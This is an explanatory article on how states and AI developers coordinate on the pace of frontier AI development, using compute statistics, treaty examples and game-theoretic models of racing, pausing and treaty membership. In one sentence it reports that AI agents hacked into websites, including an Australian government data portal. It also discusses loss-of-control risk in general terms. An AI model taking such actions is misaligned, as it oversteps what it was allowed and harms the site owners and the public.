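# How states and AI developers coordinate at global scale, and how that coordination breaks down

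## Who has to coordinate, and on what

Global coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by states, international bodies and AI companies to agree on how fast they develop the technology, how they test it and what they use it for, and to keep to those agreements. No government has authority over all of these parties. Courts and police can enforce a firm's contract inside one country, but a state that breaks a promise to another state faces only what other states decide to do about it, which may be nothing. An agreement at this scale therefore lasts only while each party prefers keeping it to leaving it, and most of the subject is working out when they do.

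The central dispute is over how fast to develop AI. Racing means developing it as fast as possible at the expense of risk reduction, while pacing means deliberately developing it more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. The dispute mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but the agenda is wider. Before US President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in November 2026, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed infrastructure hacking, help with bioweapons, AI agents that escape control, military use and mass surveillance among the issues. A government gives up little by exchanging information about such dangers but a lot by building less, and it may gain a great deal if it quietly goes on building while its rival holds back. Such a government would be defecting, which means breaking an agreement,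 openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it.

### The parties and what they control

States control territory and law. They permit data centres, restrict chip exports, command armies and can order a company to stop. Chatham House, a London policy institute, explains why the United States and China, the two states that matter most, are reluctant to use these powers to support an international agreement. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home at any time, so it gains little from binding itself internationally. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Most developing countries have no frontier developer of their own. They and many middle powers want access to American or Chinese technology, which makes them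 less willing to support strict rules.

International bodies such as the United Nations and the G20 hold almost none of these levers. They convene meetings, gather evidence and draft texts. The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it cannot override a government that disagrees. The European Union is an exception because its laws bind its members and the companies that sell there.

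AI developers decide what to train, when to release it and how much to disclose. Chatham House argues that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions, and governments lack the computers and staff to check them. In 2023, Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, whereas OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

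Compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models) is the easiest of these assets to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts it using customs records and production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. An older, often repeated figure from Epoch AI gives China 15%, but it measures the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025, so the two figures do not show that China's share fell. The figure for China is also less certain than the one for the United States, because smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate.

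Ownership is just as lopsided. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculates. The developers who use the chips are often not the owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch's estimates for December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 (a widely used AI chip), look like this:

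| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the five leading developers use a little over a third of it. This share is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same chips, but it fits Epoch AI's view that most AI compute probably goes to other users.

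The United States and China have jurisdiction over roughly four fifths of the world's AI hardware, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. An agreement would therefore need few signatories to cover most of the hardware. The remaining 18% is still about 3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That hardware is spread across many countries today, but if some of them pooled theirs, a deal between the United States and China would no longer cover everyone able to build frontier AI.

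Compute is also a poor guide to who has capable models. The American share of compute is about seven times the Chinese one, but on Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models since 2023 have trailed American ones by only seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea; companies produced over 90% of the world's notable models. In March 2026 six companies shared the top tier of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. Stanford HAI puts the four American companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) between 1,481 and 1,503 points, with Anthropic first, and the two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, at 1,449 and 1,424. Under the standard formula for such ratings, the 79-point gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek means that voters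 would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time. Votes on everyday questions probably understate differences on hard tasks. Still, it would be a mistake for any rule to treat China as a minor party because of its smaller share of compute.

### The forms an agreement takes

A binding treaty creates duties under international law, usually in two steps. A government first signs to signal intent, then ratifies to commit the state. The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, calls its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence the first legally binding international treaty in the field. Albania became its 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. Ratification has been slower. The Council of Europe announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no ratification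 by Canada, Japan, Israel or Iceland, all of which had signed by February 2025. The convention enters into force three months after it receives five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, as Eunews reported when the convention opened for signature. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not itself a member state.

A political declaration creates no legal duty, but leaders put their reputations behind the position they share. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Two years later, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Trump and Xi extended the idea to all military decisions that use AI. This covers far more decisions, but "involve humans" is loose wording, since an officer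 who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it is in some sense involved. Chatham House's judgement that rivalry between the two countries had brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill now looks too strong, given this understanding and the September 2026 agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. But neither step limits what either country may build, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

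A technical standard fixes how people build or measure something, like the shape of an electric plug. A manufacturer that departs from it mostly hurts itself, because its product no longer fits. The obvious candidate for an AI standard is a common test for dangerous capabilities, which would let a regulator in one country rely on results from another, but no such test is generally accepted. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, writes in *AI race needs a brake pedal* in The Korea Times that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, and that each company chooses its own.

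Those thresholds are company commitments, which are promises developers make about their own conduct, whether or not a government takes part. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is close to law because it describes how to meet binding obligations in the EU's AI Act. The code itself is not binding, though most major developers have accepted it.

How long an agreement lasts depends more on what each party gains by leaving than on its legal form. The United States has withdrawn from climate accords and from the World Health Organization, as Chatham House notes, while plug shapes survive for decades with hardly any enforcement.

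### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes that gain explicit. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
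| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and the same goes for B, so both race and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. Both racing is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either party could get 5 instead of 3 by switching to racing.

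Now suppose only one number changes, and the state that races alone gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a rushed system is likely to cause an accident at home.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game with two Nash equilibria. A should race if it expects B to race, and hold back if it expects B to hold back. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better when *p* exceeds one half, so reassurance can be enough. Reassurance achieves nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because A prefers to race even when it is certain that B will hold back.

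Much of the disagreement about AI is over the payoff for racing alone. Chatham House describes governments that hope for a strategic advantage no rival could match, as in the first table. Miailhe warns that a loss of control would be irreversible, and if the racer suffers that loss along with everyone else, the second table is more accurate. Governments act on the payoffs they believe in, so a real danger will not restrain them if they doubt it.

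### What repetition adds

Rivals usually meet more than once. Their interaction is then a repeated game, in which the same game is played over several rounds and a party can respond to a defection in a later round. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a party gives to a payoff one period later. Impatience and any chance that the game will end both lower this factor.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both states could agree to hold back until the other races, and then race forever. With discount factor *d*, keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. At *d* = 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and defection 9. At *d* = 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so the agreement fails.

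When the condition holds, the two states can have a self-enforcing agreement, which is one that every party prefers to keep given how the others will respond if it doesn't. Repetition makes such an agreement possible but does not guarantee it, because racing in every period is also an equilibrium. The calculation also assumes that each state sees a defection at once and can still respond. A state that expects one successful sprint to settle the contest permanently has no later periods to worry about, so its discount factor is effectively close to zero.

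### What global scale changes

Real negotiations involve many unequal parties rather than the two equal players in both games. An equal ceiling on compute would constrain the United States heavily and South Korea not at all, while a freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, which China has reason to refuse. Inequality can also help. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more room to approve talks. Other states can rely on a government's promise only to the extent that the government controls its own companies.

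Harm from AI spreads beyond the states that sign an agreement. In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, although none of the five developers in the table above is based in Australia. The benefits of safety spread too. If the leading countries slow down, the risk falls for every other country, including any that uses the pause to catch up. Economists say a country is free riding when it benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself.

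When a global agreement fails, no outside party can rescue it the way a government can rescue a failing bank. Only the parties that let it fail can do that, and they may not even agree on what happened. Chatham House points out that enforcement becomes impossible when the parties keep contesting whether anyone complied. It also suggests that durable AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than coordination. That could be right about politics, but it assumes the parties will still be able to respond after the crisis, which people worried about loss of control doubt.

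An agreement is stable if it is self-enforcing and stays so through ordinary shocks, such as an election, a sudden jump in capabilities, or an accident that looks like an attack. A stable agreement can still be worthless, for example if it requires nothing of its parties. An agreement breaks down when one or more parties stop restraining themselves and the others cannot or will not bring them back into compliance. Parties may formally withdraw, cheat without being discovered, or all ignore a text that remains in force. A violation is not a breakdown if the other parties notice it, respond to it and put it right.

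## When two rivals gain by holding back

The outcome in the two payoff tables above depended on what a state gets by racing alone, and the numbers were invented. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use meaningful quantities instead in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

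### One decision

Two countries each decide once whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one reaches AGI first and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets a smaller payoff, B. The difference, A − B, is the first-mover advantage, the extra gain from reaching a technology before a rival.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that holds back while its rival races comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country races, both pay a cost *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are then:

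| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hold back** | 0.5A + 0.5B | *x*A + (1 − *x*)B − *c* |
| **Race** | (1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c* | 0.5A + 0.5B − *c* |

If the rival holds back, racing raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), but it costs *c*. Racing is then the better reply if the gain exceeds *c*. If the rival races, the country pays *c* whatever it does, so racing brings the same gain at no extra cost and is always the better reply. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) exceeds *c* and a coordination game when it is below *c*.

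Take A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.3. The gain from racing is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and the payoffs come out as follows:

| A country's situation | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It races, its rival holds back | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 5 | 4 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 3.4 | 2.4 |

With *c* = 1, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 6.6 rather than 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 rather than 3.4 if the rival races, so both race and get 5. With *c* = 2, racing while the rival holds back brings only 5.6, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to do the same.

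Restraint is the better choice when *p* × *c* is more than the gain from racing, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. With *c* = 2, *p* must exceed 0.8, so a country that is only 70% sure of its rival will race, even though both would be better off holding back. A danger can therefore be big enough to change the type of game but too small to stop the race. With *c* = 4, the required confidence falls to 40%.

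*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. The shared loss appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when each player decides when to deploy. In RAND's model, this happens only when the rival is already racing. Fear of a disaster gives a country no reason to slow down if someone else will cause it anyway, and the two models differ on whether a country's own restraint can prevent it.

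### The same decision, round after round

Governments can change course while AGI is still being developed, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in every round. The chance that no AGI arrives in a given round is *n*. If AGI does arrive, the countries get the payoffs above and the game ends. If it doesn't, they get interim payoffs from ordinary progress in AI. Each country gets C if both held back and D if both raced. If only one raced, it gets F and the other gets E.

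Suppose both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race until AGI arrives. Keeping the agreement is worth

0.5A + 0.5B + *n*C/(1 − *n*).

Breaking it is worth

(1 − *n*)[(1 − *x*)A + *x*B − *c*] + *n*[F + 0.5A + 0.5B − *c* + *n*D/(1 − *n*)].

The first part is the defector's expected payoff if AGI arrives in the round when it breaks the agreement. The second part applies if AGI does not arrive in that round, in which case the defector gets F once and then both sides race to the end. The agreement holds when keeping it is worth more than breaking it.

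When *c* = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are C = 1, D = 0.5, E = 0 and F = 1.5. If *n* = 0.5, keeping the agreement is worth 7 and breaking it is worth 6.8, so the agreement holds. If *n* = 0.2, keeping it is worth 6.25 and breaking it about 6.6, so it fails. The agreement holds only when *n* is above about 0.41. Only the threat of retaliation makes restraint worthwhile here, because in any single round the racer gains 0.6 if AGI arrives and 0.5 if it doesn't.

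The chance of another round, *n*, plays the same role here as the discount factor did earlier. At *n* = 0.5 the average wait for AGI is two rounds, and at *n* = 0.2 it is one and a quarter. A government that expects AGI very soon has little future cooperation to lose, so an agreement that is self-enforcing today can stop being self-enforcing just because AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues keep *n* fixed and acknowledge that it may change as knowledge accumulates. If *n* falls, and both sides can foresee the round in which it becomes too low to sustain the agreement, the agreement fails before that round. Neither side will hold back in that round, so neither has anything to lose by racing in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the present.

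Because retaliation depends on noticing a defection, Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping its promises. Root (2026), another RAND author, is less hopeful about repetition. His *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as players who can also sabotage each other. Mutual sabotage is the equilibrium in his one-shot game, and repeated play makes the competition worse. He finds that cooperation is possible only after he adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation.

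### What rivals know about each other

The countries in RAND's model know all the payoffs and have equal chances. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, is mainly about what happens when rivals don't know where they stand. Each team is given a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

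In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2 face no risk of disaster at equilibrium if neither knows any capability, including its own. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and to 42% if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions when it is weak. A team that also knows its rival's capability cuts them when the rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger increases as teams know more about each other.

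Their equations contain exceptions. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public. When no team knows any capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. In their model, a lead only improves the odds of winning, and how much it improves them depends on what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, and 88% at 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly improves a team's odds. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high.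 In their main example, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness exceeds about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

When states are open with each other, they may discover that they are far apart, which gives the weaker one little reason to gamble, or that they are close, in which case they may start cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to persuade the Americans that they had already lost the race, but he never backed up the claim with evidence, and the Americans built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was public, and the real gap was small. The United States reordered its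 priorities and had its own satellite in orbit four months later.

These cases fit the model only loosely, because they show governments speeding up, which isn't the same as cutting safety, and the United States would probably have built missiles anyway. The model is still useful for thinking about AI, where rivals are close and publish test results. This combination would be dangerous if a lead of a few months settled the contest, since knowing how good a rival's models are may tempt a state to sprint. If luck, espionage or slow adoption can wipe out such a lead, openness about capabilities probably lowers the risk. Openness about compliance makes it easier for a state to hold back when it shows that the rival is keeping its promise.

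### When a pause is in a state's own interest

In May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues examined in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when self-interest would lead a state to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state races and wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state slower.

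A state receives a payoff of 1 for a safe win and 1 − W for a safe loss, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. A loss of control harms both states equally, and the harm may be far greater than the value of a win. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states and σ, the uncertainty of the technology. When σ is low, a small lead is nearly decisive.

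For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds for the cost of losing control:

| σ | W | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a coordination game whose outcome depends on trust. The last column has no counterpart in RAND's single-decision model, where neither state would hold back alone. The difference comes from an assumption about who causes the danger. In RAND's model, one racer is enough to harm both countries. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions matter, so a pausing state might still finish first and prevent the disaster. With σ = 0.1, it has an 18% chance of doing so against an equally capable racer. Pausing alone would achieve much less if the loser could go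 on to build a dangerous system of its own, which they list as a limitation.

In an unequal contest, one state may pause while the other races. Suppose that W = 1, σ = 0.1 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. When the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it is likely to win without taking risks, while the laggard races because taking risks is its best hope of winning. The laggard can be more cautious in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races for risky technologies. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

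Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of experts, and the thresholds are sensitive to that figure. Using 5% in the same formulas, with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, raises the lower threshold from 1.6 to 2.9 and reduces the upper one from 8.9 to 5.2. Both states would then race over a wider range of costs, but a smaller cost would be enough to make either pause unilaterally, because in this model a racer that takes less risk also gains less speed.

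"Moratorium" is also too strong a word for the mutual pause in the model, because one of the two states still wins safely afterward. The pause is effectively a delay during which researchers solve the safety problem completely. A lasting ban would have different payoffs, since nobody would get the prize.

The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. Both facts matter for the paper's claim that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible, though not for its algebra. The paper bases this claim on states increasingly expecting great harm from losing control of AI. Its evidence includes a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, the declaration that 28 countries signed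 at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern has spread among researchers and the public and that some governments have responded, but not how an American or Chinese leader would weigh the danger against the benefits of winning the race.

### Whose estimate of the danger counts

Nobody has measured A, B or *c*, and small differences between governments' guesses can change which game they think they are playing. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 20, twice the value of coming first in the RAND example. If racing makes the catastrophe five percentage points more likely, *c* is 1 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but at ten points *c* is 2 and it is a coordination game. Expert opinion spans that range. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, while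 between 38% and 51% of researchers in a survey of more than 2,700 saw at least a 10% chance of comparably bad outcomes. These figures describe the total risk rather than the part that racing adds, for which there is even less evidence.

The two governments may also disagree about *c*. Suppose one believes it is 1 and the other believes it is 2, with everything else as before. If they decide only once, the less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one expects this and races too, because it gets 4 by racing and 2.4 by holding back. One government's low estimate is therefore enough to make both race.

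Both governments can also end up racing when both privately put *c* at 2. If each thinks the other puts it at 1, each expects the other to race and so races too. Shared worry is not enough without common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Abraham and colleagues think the incentives will favour racing until coordination rests on common knowledge of the risks. Repetition weakens this conclusion, though. At *n* = 0.5, even a government that puts *c* at 1 will keep the agreement as long as it expects retaliation. Disagreement about the risk does the most damage when both sides think AGI is close.

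The payoffs can differ between countries for other reasons. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may care more about developing frontier models and China more about spreading and using them. A country that expects to do well by adopting what others invent has a high B and less reason to race.

States aren't single actors either. RAND's model assumes that governments direct the pace of development, but companies mostly set it, and their incentives differ from the nation's. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms and finds that above a critical market size they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is also about firms. Governments are divided too. Roussel and colleagues point to the four-year cycle of American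 presidential elections, which rewards decisions that bring quick benefits. A leader could therefore have good reason to break an agreement that the country would benefit from keeping.

### The case for racing

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes two people who think restraint is hopeless. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in 2024 that governments which take AI seriously enough to fear it will also understand that economic and military supremacy is at stake, and that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. He considered breakout, a rapid or secret advance to gain a decisive lead, too easy for any arms control agreement to survive.

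Hunter Ash objects to comparing AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, and the threat of retaliation deters its enemies. People who fear AGI think that building it and using it are the same act. A country that held back can't retaliate once its rival's system is running, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

The post replies to Ash with a calculation. It assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it alone, that side gains W if it keeps control, and everyone loses D if it doesn't. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint whenever the probability of losing control exceeds W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, this threshold is 10%. It reaches Ash's 50% only if D is no larger than W.

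The post is also right that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but fear of losing still affects how much trust is needed. Suppose winning is worth W = 1, losing control costs D = 9, and the chance of losing control is 20%. If losing to the rival costs 1, a country should hold back once it is 44% sure that the rival will. If losing costs 3, it has to be 62% sure. Ash's worry is therefore about trust, and a treaty has to address it with verification.

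Aschenbrenner's argument is harder to answer because in it the prize and the danger rise together. In the RAND example, doubling *c* from 1 to 2 turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If the same news also doubles the first-mover advantage from 8 to 16, the gain from racing becomes 3.2 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Proof that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous might therefore make governments race harder. Governments would be more likely to cooperate after evidence that raised their estimate of the danger more than their estimate of the prize, such as a leading developer losing control of its own system.

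Some arguments for racing apply only to a unilateral stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues cite, warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plans to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Holding back alone is indeed the worst outcome in the RAND table, but this objection doesn't apply to an agreement that binds both sides.

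Other critics of racing dispute the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that making AI do what its developers intend would remove only one of several catastrophic risks. A government could still misuse an obedient system, so *c* would not fall to zero even then. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add the risk of war. They doubt that either nuclear power would attack the other over activity that looks harmless, but they think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to end in war.

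Much American rhetoric is about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese restraint would give the United States no reason to slow down in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game it makes holding back more attractive to the United States. An American declaration that the race is on makes it less attractive for China to keep holding back.

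## How many countries join, and why some stay out

The two-country agreements above held because each rival could respond to the other's defection by racing. That threat weakens as the number of countries grows. If one of 100 countries starts racing, the other 99 lose little by continuing to hold back, and they would lose a great deal by racing just to punish it.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) used two models to study what treaties can achieve when no third party can enforce them. Both models suggested that such treaties achieve little. Finus and McGinty (2015) call this the paradox of cooperation, because stable agreements achieve the least where cooperation matters most.

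### Four members out of a hundred

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simple version of the problem in which the benefit rises by the same amount with each country that holds back. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. A country that holds back gives up 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country that holds back alone ends up 2.5 worse off, but if all 100 hold back, each ends up 96.5 better off (100 − 3.5).

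*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) explains that treaty models usually have three stages. Each country first decides whether to join, then the members choose what is best for them as a group, and finally the outsiders choose for themselves. In this example, outsiders never hold back, because they would lose 3.5 and gain only 1. Members hold back only if there are at least four of them, since three would each gain 3 and lose 3.5, leaving them worse off than if they had done nothing.

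| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 96.5 | no outsiders | 99 |

If a country leaves the four-member treaty, the other three stop holding back and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.5, so it stays. A fifth country gets 4 outside the treaty and would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 inside, so it doesn't join. In any larger treaty, a country gains by leaving, because the remaining members still do better if they keep holding back. A treaty of all 100 countries would therefore lose members until four were left.

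Those four countries gain 2 between them and the 96 outsiders gain 384, for a total of 386. Full cooperation would yield 9,650, so 96% of the possible gain is lost. Every country would rather be one of the 96 than one of the four, and the model does not determine which four join.

The 100 countries might try to prevent this by agreeing that everyone will race if anyone leaves. But once a country has left, each of the other 99 would have to give up 95.5 to carry out the threat, and the leaver knows they probably won't. Barrett therefore required treaties to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that members must still want to carry out a punishment when the time comes.

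The stable number of members is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 50.5, 51 countries join. At a cost of 99.5, all 100 join, but each gains only 0.5, so the wide membership achieves little. Barrett accordingly found that, depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be a small number.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found that stable groups are even smaller when members cut emissions further as more countries join. Each new member then has to do more than it would have done alone, and countries are more tempted to leave as the treaty grows. In his simple version, stable groups have only two or three countries, however many exist. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

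Finus and McGinty show that a treaty can achieve much more when countries differ in their costs and benefits, as real countries do, particularly if those that gain most compensate the others. *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025) finds that at most three countries join without such payments, half of all countries join when members pay outsiders, and potentially every country joins when outsiders can pay too.

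### Making it expensive to stay outside

In the worked example, a country gains 2.5 by staying out of a treaty that will go ahead anyway. Any penalty larger than 2.5 removes that incentive. Suppose members restrict trade with outsiders, and each member's restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.05. An outsider then loses 2 if there are 40 members, so it stays out, but loses 3 if there are 60, so it joins. Once membership passes 50, every remaining country wants to join and no member wants to leave.

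A treaty with 20 members still stalls, so trade restrictions work only if countries expect enough others to join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared goal produces at best a coordination game, which is still an improvement on a prisoner's dilemma.

The standard example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Members banned much of the trade with non-members in CFCs and products that used them. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that a manufacturer therefore could not escape the rules by moving to a non-member country and selling back to members.

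Another device is a minimum participation clause, which lets a treaty take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified it. If the clause in the example required all 100, a country that refused would get 0 instead of 96.5, so each would join. But if 99 ratified and one held out, the 99 could get 95.5 each instead of 0 by dropping the clause and going ahead, and the holdout would get 99. A high threshold also gives individual countries a veto. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, needed 55 ratifications, including countries with 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out, the treaty depended on Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004.

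A lower threshold can still reassure countries that they won't be bound alone. When the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, it had only 29 member states plus the European Community, but they accounted for 82% of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled (Gilligan 2004). The Council of Europe's AI convention can take effect without any country that has a frontier developer, so its entry into force would give a government almost no assurance that its main competitors will be bound.

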